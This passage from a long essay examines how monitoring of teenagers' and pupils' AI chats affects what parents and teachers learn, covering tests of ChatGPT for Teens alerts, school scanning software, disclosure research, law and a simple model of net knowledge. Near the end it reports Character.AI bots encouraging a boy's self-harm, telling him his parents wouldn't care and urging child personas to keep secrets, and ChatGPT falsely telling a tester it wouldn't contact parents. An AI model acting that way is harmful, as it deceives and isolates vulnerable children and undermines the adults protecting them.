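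If so, monitoring could reduce what an observer learns in two ways, because people would disclose less and the summaries would miss more of what they did disclose. Suppose a pupil who doesn't know about the summaries types ten important things a month. If the summaries cover 80% of them, his teacher learns eight. Once he knows, he types only seven and words some of them vaguely, so coverage falls to 60% and his teacher learns about four. Both percentages are invented, but a researcher could measure the second effect quite easily by writing a plain and a guarded version of each of a hundred conversations, with the same facts in both, and comparing how much of each version reaches the summary.

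The person a summary describes is often best placed to correct it, because she remembers the conversation. Showing her the summary before her mother reads it would probably remove many of the invented details, since she has every reason to object to them. She has much less reason to point out an omission, especially of something she wanted to hide.

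## Checking alerts for missed cases and false alarms

The company either contacts the mother or doesn't, so an alert can't be partly right the way a recap can. Coverage and faithfulness therefore can't measure how well alerts work. The company can make the wrong decision in two ways. In a *missed case*, the daughter is in danger but the company sends no alert. In a *false alarm*, the company sends an alert although she is safe.

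A mother will often discover a false alarm when she talks to her daughter, but nothing prompts her to look for a missed case. With alerts on, she is likely to take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warns that alerts "may not identify every concern", but a parent who reads that once and then gets no alerts for a year may forget it.

### A test of ChatGPT's alerts

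In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, tested them with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and published the results that October in a report also called *ChatGPT for Teens*. Many prompts covered other topics, such as homework, but two of the tests produced evidence about alerts.

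In one test, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as one of four teenagers in crisis. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included an explicit mention of the danger, but no parent account received an alert.

The other test ran for weeks on two accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one before the launch and one after:

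| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, such as a hotline | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days | Under an hour |

The alert count in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) doesn't mean that OpenAI missed more than 99% of the danger, because no parent needs 251 alerts about one child. The parent in the second test would have received one alert about self-harm and one about disordered eating, which is enough to start a conversation. However, neither alert gave the time of the chat that had prompted it, and OpenAI sent no more alerts as the testers kept typing about the same subjects.

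The three-day delay before the launch is harder to defend. When the institute tested mental health apps for teenagers, similar messages prompted a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a message is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT for homework for months might trigger no alert the first time she mentions suicide. But the accounts also differed in other ways. The new ones were free, while the two that produced alerts were paid. The new ones had also been linked to a parent more recently, which is the basis of OpenAI's objection. In addition, OpenAI's alerts about eating disorders started only on 10 September, so no earlier conversation on that subject could have triggered one.

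### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI called the findings inaccurate because most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls became active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before it can send alerts. It then mentioned the delay on its help pages. A representative told Tech Times UK that the company needs the time to check identities so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult.

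The institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Its head, Tom Siegel, said that several had passed the waiting period and still produced no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

How much the test can tell us depends on how many accounts "several" means. If 13 accounts had passed the waiting period, the lack of alerts would suggest that OpenAI catches at most about one in five such conversations. If only four had, it could be catching as many as one in two. So the test shows that OpenAI can miss explicit talk of suicide, but not how often it does.

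The waiting period also can't explain the alert that took three days. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that Common Sense Media had already found in November 2025 that alerts took at least 24 hours. The waiting period is itself a weakness, because a parent who links the accounts after a frightening evening may assume the alerts will work that night.

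The Youth AI Safety Institute lists the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, among its funders, so one could suspect it of bias in either direction. The institute says that funders have no influence over its results, and it published OpenAI's point about the waiting period alongside its own findings. OpenAI could settle much of the argument with its own data. One expert interviewed by Engadget asked how many chats the company flags and reviews each day, and how long reviewers spend on each.

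### What test accounts can't show

The testers followed scripts, and their personas stated the danger within the first few exchanges. A real 15-year-old might only hint at it, so OpenAI could miss real teenagers more often than it missed these personas. But a real account contains months of ordinary conversations that may help a reviewer judge what a message means. A reviewer who saw one "child" describe symptoms of a dozen conditions might reasonably suspect a test.

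The test also provides little evidence about false alarms to parents. The closest is that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one. After the launch, it also failed to offer any resource in reply to 26% of the prompts that did need one. But these figures describe ChatGPT's replies to the teenager, and OpenAI decides separately whether to alert a parent. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed these findings too, saying its larger dataset showed ChatGPT displaying hotlines to under-18s more often during the period.

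In a better test, researchers would link all the accounts a day in advance, give half of them months of homework chat, and then type the same messages into each. To count false alarms, they would also need accounts where the conversation is gloomy but nothing is wrong, such as one about sad songs and the end of *Romeo and Juliet*.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good system can send more false alarms than true ones if danger is rare. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 teenagers' accounts, and 50 of the teenagers are in real danger. The system detects 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

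- True alerts: 80% of 50 = 40
- Missed cases: 50 − 40 = 10
- False alarms: 1% of 9,950 = about 100

Only 40 of the 140 alerts, or 29%, are about a teenager in danger. A parent who gets one should take it seriously, because it raises the chance that her child is in danger from 0.5% to 29%. But the child is probably safe, so she should ask questions before making accusations.

By the same figures, the other 9,860 families get no alert, and ten of them, or about 1 in 990, have a child in danger. That is about a fifth of the risk across all the families. If the system detected only 20% of the teenagers in danger, the risk in a family that got no alert would be about 1 in 250, only slightly below the overall risk.

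These results depend on how common danger is among the people monitored. If a clinic used the same system for 10,000 patients of whom 500 were in danger, it would get 400 true alerts and 95 false ones. A school that scans everyone's homework should expect mostly false alarms, because very few of its students are in danger.

Monitoring software can give each conversation a score for how dangerous it looks, and the company chooses the score at which it acts. Lowering this threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless ones. The detection and false alarm rates below are invented, but the pattern is typical:

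| Threshold | In danger and detected | Safe but flagged | True alerts | False alarms | Missed cases | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 25 | 10 | 25 | 71% |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 40 | 100 | 10 | 29% |
| Low | 96% | 5% | 48 | 498 | 2 | 9% |

Lowering the alert threshold from high to medium finds 15 more teenagers in danger, with six false alarms for each. Lowering it from medium to low finds only eight more, with about 50 false alarms for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a false alarm does to a family. Fifty false alarms may be acceptable for finding one suicidal child if each leads to a short, kind conversation, but they do much more harm if each leads to a search of a teenager's room.

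OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that, for self-harm, it would rather alert a parent when there might be no real danger than "stay silent". But it describes its alerts about violence as "designed to be narrow". Neither statement gives a rate, so a parent can't tell which row of the table applies to her.

Human reviewers can reduce false alarms without changing the threshold. If reviewers read the 140 conversations flagged at the medium setting, correctly dismissed 90% of the false alarms, and mistakenly dismissed 10% of the true alerts, parents would get 36 true alerts and ten false alarms. Four more teenagers in danger would go unnoticed, and strangers would have read the private chats of about 100 teenagers who were safe.

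### False alarms in schools

The best real-world figures come from American schools that scan pupils' documents, emails and messages. The rates may differ for chats with an AI system, where the software has a longer conversation to analyze.

The monitoring company Gaggle alerted schools in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, that school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. One former student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The school called in pupils from a photography class over suspected nudity in their photos, and those who had kept copies could show that it was a mistake. Officials later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

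If about a third of the alerts were worth following up, Lawrence did slightly better than the medium threshold above. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but nobody knows how many it missed, since a count of alerts can't include them. Lurye notes that companies don't publish their false alarm rates, and the Associated Press got the Lawrence data only through a public records request.

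The share of pupils flagged varies widely between districts. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district, within a year. At the district's arts school it flagged about one in four, including a girl whom the principal's office called in over a mildly violent short story. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received fewer than 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. The Florida programme may have seen only the most serious alerts, but pupils in Vancouver can't be in danger 80 times as often as those in Polk County, so most of the difference must come from the settings, what each district counts, and what its pupils write.

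A school's response to an alert can do more damage than the alert itself. In Polk County, the alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law that allows compulsory mental health examinations. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, so these can't all be counted as false alarms. In Tennessee, Gaggle's software flagged an offensive joke about killing people that a 13-year-old girl had made in a chat with friends, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother said she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But the school had little discretion, because state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police.

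A counsellor in the Vancouver district welcomed even alerts that turned out to be minor, because they gave her a reason to meet pupils she didn't know. A pupil might also welcome the meeting, or might wonder what else the school had read.

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025, alleging "drag-net searches and seizures" of pupils' expression without any suspicion of wrongdoing (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*). The court hasn't yet decided whether the scanning was lawful, and a jury trial is due in January 2027. But the judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had broken the state's open records law (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The students had been trying to find out why the district had switched from Gaggle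 to a similar service without announcing it.

### How both errors could lead to hiding

A false alarm exposes someone who did nothing dangerous. The student whose friend's essay mentioned mental health could reasonably decide to keep those words off her school account, and if she later became depressed, she would have a reason to write about it elsewhere. At a school where the software has flagged one pupil in four, almost everyone will know someone who has had to explain a story or a joke, so false alarms may discourage many more people from writing openly than they expose.

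Pupils can also respond openly. The Lawrence students wrote about the software in their newspaper, negotiated with administrators and went to court. The administrators agreed to exempt student journalists from the scanning, but Schneider reports that, according to the lawsuit, they never did. Surveys have found that many pupils hold back when schools monitor them, but no one appears to have compared what pupils write before and after a false alarm.

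A missed case can mislead both parent and child. ChatGPT told a Youth AI Safety Institute tester, who was using an account with alerts switched on, that it wouldn't contact parents. A child who believed this might say more, and would have good reason not to trust the chatbot again if an alert did go out. If no alert went out, the child's parents would keep assuming that all was well.

Some teenagers' accounts can't produce an alert. The institute's testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then typed about 1,000 prompts over seven days about topics like puberty and middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched on the teenage protections. OpenAI told Fried that its age check uses several signals and can take up to two weeks. So a teenager who wants to avoid alerts could open a second account with a false age.

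Before the test, Torney and Radesky warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety. That is plausible, but researchers haven't measured whether parents with alerts ask their children fewer questions. If they do, a weak system could leave them knowing less than they would without alerts. Suppose the parents of the 50 teenagers in danger would discover 15 of the cases by asking. With alerts that catch 80%, parents learn of 40 cases even if they never ask. With alerts that catch 20%, they learn of only ten if the parents who receive no alert are reassured and stop asking. If those parents kept asking and were as successful as before, they would discover another 12 cases, for a total of 22.

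## Terms of monitoring that keep people talking

The daughter's reaction to being monitored will depend on more than the kind of report her mother gets. Her mother still has to decide whether to tell her about the monitoring, whether she can refuse it, whether she can read and correct each report first, what consequences a report can have, and when the monitoring will end. Schools, clinics and employers face the same decisions. Hardly anyone has tested these terms on AI chats, but psychologists have studied which questions teenagers think their parents have a right to ask.

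### What teenagers think parents may know

The psychologist Judith Smetana and her colleagues distinguish between *prudential* matters, which affect a teenager's own health or safety, and *personal* ones, such as friends and pocket money. Teenagers tend to accept that parents have a say in prudential matters but to regard personal ones as their own business.

Rote and Smetana, in *Acceptability of Information Management Strategies*, asked 174 American families how acceptable it would be for a teenager to keep things from parents. The teenagers were nearly 16 on average. The personal matters were free time, spending money and having a crush, and the prudential ones were alcohol, drugs and texting while driving. These are the average ratings from the first survey, where 1 means "definitely wrong" and 5 means "definitely OK":

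| What the teenager does | Personal: teenagers | Personal: mothers | Prudential: teenagers | Prudential: mothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells only if asked | 3.87 | 3.53 | 2.94 | 1.76 |
| Avoids the subject | 3.67 | 3.08 | 2.47 | 1.32 |
| Leaves out important details | 3.56 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.22 |
| Lies | 3.09 | 2.26 | 1.96 | 1.14 |

Even the teenagers leaned towards thinking it wrong to hide something dangerous, and mothers were fairly relaxed about a teenager who kept quiet about a crush. An alert about danger therefore roughly matches what both generations think a parent should be allowed to know. A topic report covers everything, so the mother also learns about matters her daughter considers private, such as the quarrel.

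The ratings come from mostly white, middle-class families, and only about 15% of those eligible took part. Rote and Smetana also didn't ask about self-harm, which clearly threatens a girl's health, though she may still regard her sadness as personal.

Teenagers also hide things they believe they ought to tell their parents. According to earlier research that Rote and Smetana cite, teenagers conceal dangerous behaviour mainly to avoid punishment and personal matters mainly to keep their independence. Leaving personal subjects out of a report would address the concern about independence but not the fear of punishment, which depends on how parents respond.

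Trust matters too. The Center for Research and Outreach's *Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent-Parent Relationships* summarises a 2006 study by Smetana and colleagues of about 275 teenagers. Those who told their parents most tended to have parents who trusted and accepted them, and to feel obliged to tell. The teenagers in the study also told their mothers less than their mothers thought.

### Monitoring without controlling

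Parents can monitor a great deal without being controlling. Rodríguez-Meirinhos, Vansteenkiste and colleagues compared 218 Spanish teenagers whom doctors had referred to mental health services with 218 similar teenagers from schools in *When is Parental Monitoring Effective?* (2019). They asked how much parents monitored, how much they supported their child's autonomy, and how much they controlled the child through guilt, shame and similar pressure. Supporting autonomy means offering choices within limits, giving reasons for rules and taking the child's feelings seriously. In both groups, how much parents monitored was almost unrelated to how much they used this kind of pressure.

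The teenagers doing best had parents who monitored a lot and supported their autonomy, while those doing worst had parents who monitored little but were controlling. The study measured happiness and behaviour problems, not secrecy, so it doesn't show that explaining a report to a teenager will make her hide less.

For *Parental Solicitation and Adolescents' Information Management*, Baudat, Van Petegem and colleagues (2019) surveyed 351 Swiss teenagers about secrecy and lying. Those with more supportive parents kept fewer secrets (a correlation of −0.47 for both mothers and fathers) and told fewer lies (−0.61 for mothers and −0.55 for fathers).

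Teenagers lied less when supportive parents asked more questions, but lied more when controlling fathers did. Unexpectedly, more questions from controlling fathers also went with fewer secrets. All of this comes from one survey, so some parents may have become controlling because they had caught their child lying.

In *The role of observed autonomy support, reciprocity, and need satisfaction*, Wuyts, Soenens and colleagues (2018) rated how supportive 62 Belgian mothers were during a ten-minute conversation with their child about friendships. According to Baudat and colleagues, the children of more supportive mothers disclosed more about their friends. A review of this line of research, *How Can Parents Monitor Adolescents’ Activities and Encourage Volitional Disclosure?* (2024), concludes that supportive communication makes monitoring more beneficial and controlling communication makes it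 counterproductive.

For the mother with the topic report, supportive monitoring would mean explaining why she turned it on, listening to her daughter's objections and accepting that her daughter may not want to discuss everything on the list. She can't do any of this if she opens the report in secret and then asks a pointed question at dinner.

### Whether to tell, and whether to ask

The main argument for telling people they are being monitored is that they can then hear the reasons and object. There is also a practical argument, since the Dutch tracking study suggests that secret monitoring rarely stays secret.

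But a person in danger who knows about the reports can avoid them. Suppose 100 teenagers would each mention self-harm to a chatbot every month if they didn't know their parents got reports. If their parents tell them, 30 switch to another app at once and 70 stay. If the parents keep quiet, all 100 stay at first, but each month a tenth of those who still don't know find out, and 80% of those who find out leave. After four months 72 are left, and after five months 67.

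With these invented figures, secret monitoring reaches more teenagers for the first few months and fewer after that. A parent who fears for her child's life this week may reasonably look at the phone without asking, but that is a poor argument for secret weekly reports that continue for years.

Parents can also tell a teenager that alerts exist, and who receives them, without explaining exactly what triggers one. OpenAI does something similar. When Engadget asked which conversations about eating disorders would lead to an alert, the company said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could. A teenager who doesn't know exactly what triggers an alert can't easily word her messages to avoid one, but she may avoid harmless subjects to be safe.

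Letting people refuse monitoring has a bigger drawback, because those with the most to hide can refuse. All three child-safety experts Engadget interviewed called it a weakness that ChatGPT's alerts depend on linked accounts. One of them, Josh Golin of the campaign group Fairplay, said most parents don't use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. He prefers protective settings that are on by default and that parents can relax.

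The mother might insist on some monitoring but let her daughter choose between a weekly list of topics and a rare alert. Baudat and colleagues count choice within limits as part of supporting autonomy, though they didn't test it with reports like these.

### Seeing and correcting the summary

If the daughter sees the same report as her mother at the same time, she doesn't have to guess what her mother knows. Sharing a weekly list this way makes her almost no less safe, because her mother still gets all of it. Sharing an alert is riskier, since a frightened teenager might panic before an adult reaches her.

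Showing her the report a day before it is sent would let her bring up the difficult subject herself. The day's delay would matter little for a list of topics but a great deal for an alert. The evidence that a preview keeps people talking is indirect. Patients in the English fracture clinic said that being able to review the notes would reassure them, but nobody checked whether it made them more open.

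Editing is the riskiest of these options. It helped people remove identifying details in the interview experiment described earlier, but it would also let the daughter remove the question about self-harm.

A safer rule would let her add to the summary but not delete anything from it. If the software wrongly reported that she had apologised to her friend, she could write "I haven't" beside the sentence, and her mother would see both. A pupil could do the same with a recap that called him frustrated. Whoever runs the system could then check disputed sentences against the transcript and find some of the software's errors without reading every chat.

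### What the observer may do with it

Since teenagers hide dangerous behaviour mainly to avoid punishment, the most useful promise a parent can make may be not to punish her child for anything she learns from a report. She would still need to be free to protect the child. A mother who reads that her son has been driving drunk should take away the car keys, but she doesn't need to ground him for a month as well.

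Some alerts are useful only if parents can act on them. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist interviewed by Engadget, supports alerts about eating disorders because in one of the most effective treatments for teenagers, parents actively help restore the child's weight. Fitzsimmons-Craft acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. An alert about their child might do more good if it went to another trusted adult.

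Golin also thinks parents should know when a child is struggling, but wants companies to first test on a small group whether alerts leave teenagers better off.

In a school or company, the promise is more credible if the person who reads the reports can't punish anyone. A counsellor could read the pupils' summaries and pass on only what a teacher needs to know. In Schlund and Zitek's call-centre experiment, people objected less to software that monitored them to help them improve than to software that graded them. But if the counsellor keeps quiet about cheating, the teacher has to find it some other way.

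### Apps that share the oversight

A few researchers have built these terms into software. *Circle of Trust* (Ghosh, Hughes and Wisniewski, 2020) describes an Android app for monitoring a child's text messages. At first the parent can read every message. Parent and child then negotiate which contacts to trust. For a trusted contact, the parent sees only a summary and any messages the software flags as risky. The summary gives the number of messages, how positive or negative they were, and what was in the pictures.

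The researchers asked 17 parent-child pairs, with children aged 9 to 17, to compare the Circle of Trust app with the features of ordinary parental control apps. Both parents and children significantly preferred Circle of Trust, which they found less invasive and expected to improve trust and communication. But those who cared most about transparency and control preferred the ordinary features, and the app suited teenagers better than younger children.

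This comes closest to testing summaries against full text in families, and the result favours summaries. However, it measured opinions, not whether children texted more openly or moved to another app. The software flagged only swearing and sexual images, so it could have missed a calm message about self-harm to a trusted friend.

A chatbot is a single contact, so a family copying this design would have to negotiate by subject instead. They might agree that the mother gets no information about conversations on friends, a summary of those on health, and an alert if there is danger. This would roughly match the distinction between personal and prudential matters, if the software could sort the conversations correctly.

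Another app, CO-oPS, lets each member of a group see which apps the others have installed and what those apps have permission to do, such as read the phone's location (*Examining Caregiving Roles to Differentiate the Effects of Using a Mobile App*, 2024). Everyone has the same powers, and anyone can hide an app from the rest.

In 2022, 19 pairs of parents and teenagers tried an app that let them review each other's phones, in a study by its developers. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) reports that both generations valued this ability, but parents disliked giving up control and teenagers felt it wasn't their place to check on their parents. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers develop app that promotes shared responsibility between parents and teens* (2022) quotes one of the developers as saying that the benefits would "rely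 heavily on buy-in" from both sides.

The developers also asked about adding relatives. Parents worried that the relatives would blame them for what their teenagers did online, so *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) recommends letting people choose what each relative sees. In a later study, people used the app for a month with groups they formed themselves, which could include friends, neighbours and colleagues.

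The CO-oPS results are a reason not to rely on reciprocity to make monitoring feel fair, although a list of installed apps is much less intimate than a conversation with a chatbot. A mother could offer to share her own list of AI topics with her daughter, but the daughter may not want to see it.

The most developed proposal for AI chats is still a compromise by Driscoll and colleagues, which has not been tested. It keeps chats private unless an alert and a conversation show that more monitoring is needed.

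### When monitoring ends

Parents of older children in the same study expected to monitor less closely as their children grew up, and some evidence suggests they should. *Exploring the Impact of Perceived Parental Oversight on Problematic Smartphone Use* found that restrictions reduced phone and internet use most among children aged 10 to 12 and worked less well as children got older. It cites earlier studies in which 15- to 18-year-olds resisted control more and were better at evading it. Teenagers that age would be just as capable of avoiding a summary, though they may have less reason to.

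An end date also gives the monitored person a reason to cooperate. A parent could agree to review the reports every three months and stop them at 17 unless something serious has come up. However, a teenager can wait for the date, and danger may begin the week after. If the alerts are reliable, a family could reduce this risk by ending the topic report first and keeping the alerts.

The terms should also say when the observer deletes old reports, since these remain after new ones stop. A pupil who asked about panic attacks at 13 may not want a teacher to find the summary when she is 17.

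### What the law requires

The law covers some of these terms, but often gives rights to the parent instead of the teenager. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule lets parents of children under 13 review the personal information an online service has collected from their child and have it deleted. The rule doesn't give these rights to parents of older children.

American schools that receive federal education money must also follow the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act. Parents can inspect the records a school keeps about their child and ask for corrections. If the school refuses even after a hearing, they can add a statement to the record. These rights pass to the student at 18. A stored summary about a named pupil would probably count as such a record, so if a girl complains about her parents to a school chatbot, they may later have the right to read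 the summary.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives monitored people more rights. Article 13 requires an organisation that collects people's data to tell them why it is doing so, who will receive the data, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. Article 15 lets them ask for a copy. Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement like the "I haven't" in the daughter's summary. The regulation exempts purely personal and household activity, so it applies more to the company that writes the report than to the mother reading it.

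It also discourages schools and employers from relying on consent. According to one of its recitals, which explain how to interpret the articles, consent isn't a valid basis for using someone's data where there is a clear imbalance of power. For example, a worker who clicks "agree" because the manager is waiting hasn't chosen freely.

New York's Civil Rights Law requires private employers that monitor staff's email, internet use or phone calls to give new hires written notice, get them to acknowledge it, and display the notice at work. The notice can be general, so an employer can obey the law without explaining what a summary contains or letting anyone correct it.

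Lawmakers have been slower to decide what parents may see of a teenager's AI chats. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for referring users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but doesn't require them to alert parents. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a proposal from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Congress and the states should go further.

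### Putting safety first

The institute wants every child's AI account to be linked to a parent's by default. The parent would choose how much to see, from an occasional alert to detailed monitoring, and the child would have no say. The institute bases this proposal on cases where parents tried hard to find out what was wrong and couldn't.

The parents of a Texas boy known in court papers as J.F. had banned social media, limited his apps, searched his phone and asked his therapist for help. According to their lawsuit, it took them months to discover that Character.AI's chatbots had been encouraging him to harm himself. When he thought of showing them his scars, a bot told him that his parents didn't sound like people who would care.

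These lawsuits describe software that encouraged teenagers to hide things, whereas most research on disclosure assumes that teenagers decide alone what to tell. The America First Policy Institute also cites 50 hours of tests in which Character.AI's bots routinely told testers posing as children to keep the relationship secret from their parents. Even a child with a warm, trusting mother may keep that secret for a chatbot they talk to every night, and she can't negotiate terms for a conversation she doesn't know about.

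The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, supports a narrower measure, which is to alert parents to signs of self-harm. According to the institute, OpenAI's software had flagged more than 300 of his messages for self-harm, but no warning reached his parents. An alert would have told them that something was wrong without a weekly list of everything else he discussed, so safety and privacy did not have to conflict in this case. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether they have to conflict as much as companies suggest.

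They do conflict in the institute's plan for alerts, which would tell parents when software detects words such as "depressed", "anxiety", "sex" or "murder". A pupil who asked for help with *Macbeth* could trigger an alert. A girl who wanted to know whether her anxiety was normal would have to let her mother find out or not ask. The parents who worry most would be the least likely to see such a question.

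## Measuring whether the observer ends up knowing more

Even a school that chooses its terms carefully won't know whether teachers learn more from the summaries than they miss because pupils have become guarded. A simple model shows how the gain and the loss combine, using invented figures because nobody has measured all the real ones in one place.

### A simple model

Take everything important that happens to a person in a month, whether or not anyone finds out about it. Four shares determine how much of it the observer knows:

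- *d₀* is the share the person tells the observer directly before monitoring begins.
- *d₁* is the share she tells the observer directly once monitoring has begun.
- *s* is the share of the rest that she still types into the monitored chat.
- *r* is the share of those typed matters that the summary reports.

Before monitoring, the observer knows *d₀*. Afterwards, the observer knows *d₁* + (1 − *d₁*) × *s* × *r*.

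| | *d₀* | *d₁* | *s* | *r* | Known with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils keep using the chatbot | 30% | 25% | 50% | 60% | 47.5% |
| Pupils take their worries elsewhere | 30% | 20% | 15% | 50% | 26% |

Suppose a class has 200 important matters in a month, and pupils told their teacher about 60 of them before she had summaries of their chatbot conversations. If they now tell her about 50 and type 75 of the other 150 into the chatbot, and the summaries report 45 of those, she knows of 95. If they instead tell her about 40 and type only 24 of the other 160, and the summaries report 12 of those, she knows of 52, fewer than before.

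The teacher gains when *d₁* + (1 − *d₁*)*sr* is greater than *d₀*. Subtracting *d₁* from both sides and dividing by (1 − *d₁*) gives the break-even point:

*s* × *r* = (*d₀* − *d₁*) / (1 − *d₁*)

In the second case, the summaries would have to reveal 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%, of the matters pupils hadn't told her about to make up the loss, but they reveal only 15% × 50% = 7.5%. With the same chats, they would have to report 83% of what pupils typed, rather than 50%. If pupils typed about fewer than 12.5% of those matters, even a perfect summary couldn't make up the loss.

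The break-even point is higher for people who already tell a lot. If a girl goes from telling her mother 60% of what matters to telling her 50%, the summary has to reveal 20% of what she leaves out for her mother to know as much as before. The break-even point is zero for a boy who never told his parents anything. It is also zero if the report leads to good conversations and *d₁* doesn't fall, which is what Meta hopes for when it suggests questions for parents to ask.

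The model counts a maths test and a suicidal thought as one matter each, so a school should calculate the result separately for serious matters. Parents may have more to lose there than one would expect. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts had never told their parents, which means that most had told them at some point. For example, parents might hear directly about 60% of serious matters before monitoring and 50% afterwards. If teenagers typed 20% of the other half into the monitored chat, and the summaries reported 60% of those, parents would then know about 56% of serious matters, down from 60%, even if they knew more about everything else.

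The model leaves out effects of monitoring other than what the observer learns. Monitoring may deter pupils from having a chatbot write their essays, but a pupil may also lose help if she stops asking anyone about her panic attacks. It may also harm relationships, since a daughter may tell her mother as much as before but trust her less. The model also has no penalty for a summary that invents something, so researchers should count the observer's false beliefs separately.

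### Comparing people with and without reports

The best test would randomly assign classes to four groups, in which teachers get no report, a topic report, a recap, or the full transcript. Every pupil would use the same chatbot and know what her teacher gets. The group without reports would show how much pupils would have told their teachers anyway, so it would supply *d₀* even if habits change during the year. Comparing that group with the recap group would give the net effect of recaps. Comparing the recap and transcript groups would show whether people say more when the observer sees less, which earlier experiments left open.

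Every pupil in a class should be assigned to the same kind of report, or to none, because pupils talk to each other. A boy in the group without reports may grow cautious after his friend's teacher asks about something in a summary.

A school that wants to introduce summaries in every class eventually can still learn something about their effects by randomly choosing which classes start first. If a third of the classes start in September, a third in January and a third in April, the school can compare classes that have started with those that haven't. That comparison ends when the last classes start, so the school would learn little about whether pupils relax or become more guarded over several years.

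Surveys of families who chose for themselves how much to monitor can't show what would happen if a mother started asking more questions. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* found that, within the same family, increases in parents' questions went with increases in what teenagers told them. Selçuk and colleagues also found that asking and telling went together at any one time, but asking didn't predict later telling.

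Burke and colleagues' own study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether monitoring left parents knowing more than they otherwise would have. They surveyed 217 American parents who had recently received an alert about suicide risk from MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's messages, searches and social media. Of these parents, 32% said they first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk, and 72% said it had made them closer to their child.

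This is some of the most encouraging evidence for alerts, and the 32% suggests that parents can learn things from software that their children don't tell them. But the researchers wanted to study responses to what parents saw as a real risk, so they left out parents who weren't concerned after reading the alert. They also didn't ask the children whether they felt closer too, or whether they had since moved to another app. Nobody outside the company has validated the alerts.

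Researchers can also compare the same person under different conditions. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject every three days, 19 times. Each time, each person had a random 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned the tracking of people's data. For example, one article covered abortion bans in American states, and the version that mentioned tracking covered women who had deleted period-tracking apps for fear of how others might use the data.

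After reading about tracking, people were less comfortable sharing their opinions online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and their odds of answering a personal question fell by 23%. But people who happened to get more of the tracking articles over the six weeks weren't clearly more guarded than those who got fewer, except about searching for information. Large, lasting differences between people may have hidden the effect, as differences between families can.

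A school could copy this by drawing lots each Monday to decide whether a pupil's teacher will get a summary that week, and telling the pupil the result. But a pupil might save her worries for the weeks without a summary, which would make monitoring look more inhibiting than it would be if it never stopped. Or she might stay wary all the time, which would make monitoring look harmless because she would hide as much in the weeks without a summary as in the weeks with one.

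No one seems to have registered a trial of monitoring people's AI chats. The closest registered trials test something else. One at UC Irvine assigns some parents and children to use a chatbot when they argue, to see whether they get along better. *The Effect of AI vs Human Monitoring on Intrinsic Motivation* (Abel, 2026) is a registered experiment on whether people lose motivation when AI, rather than a human, evaluates their work.

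### Finding out what people didn't say

Researchers cannot calculate any of the four shares from the summaries alone, because they also need to know about matters that never reached the summaries. The simplest source is a confidential diary in which the pupil lists, once a week, what has mattered to her. For each item, she records whether she told her teacher, whether she typed it into the school's chatbot, and whether she asked another AI service, a friend or nobody.

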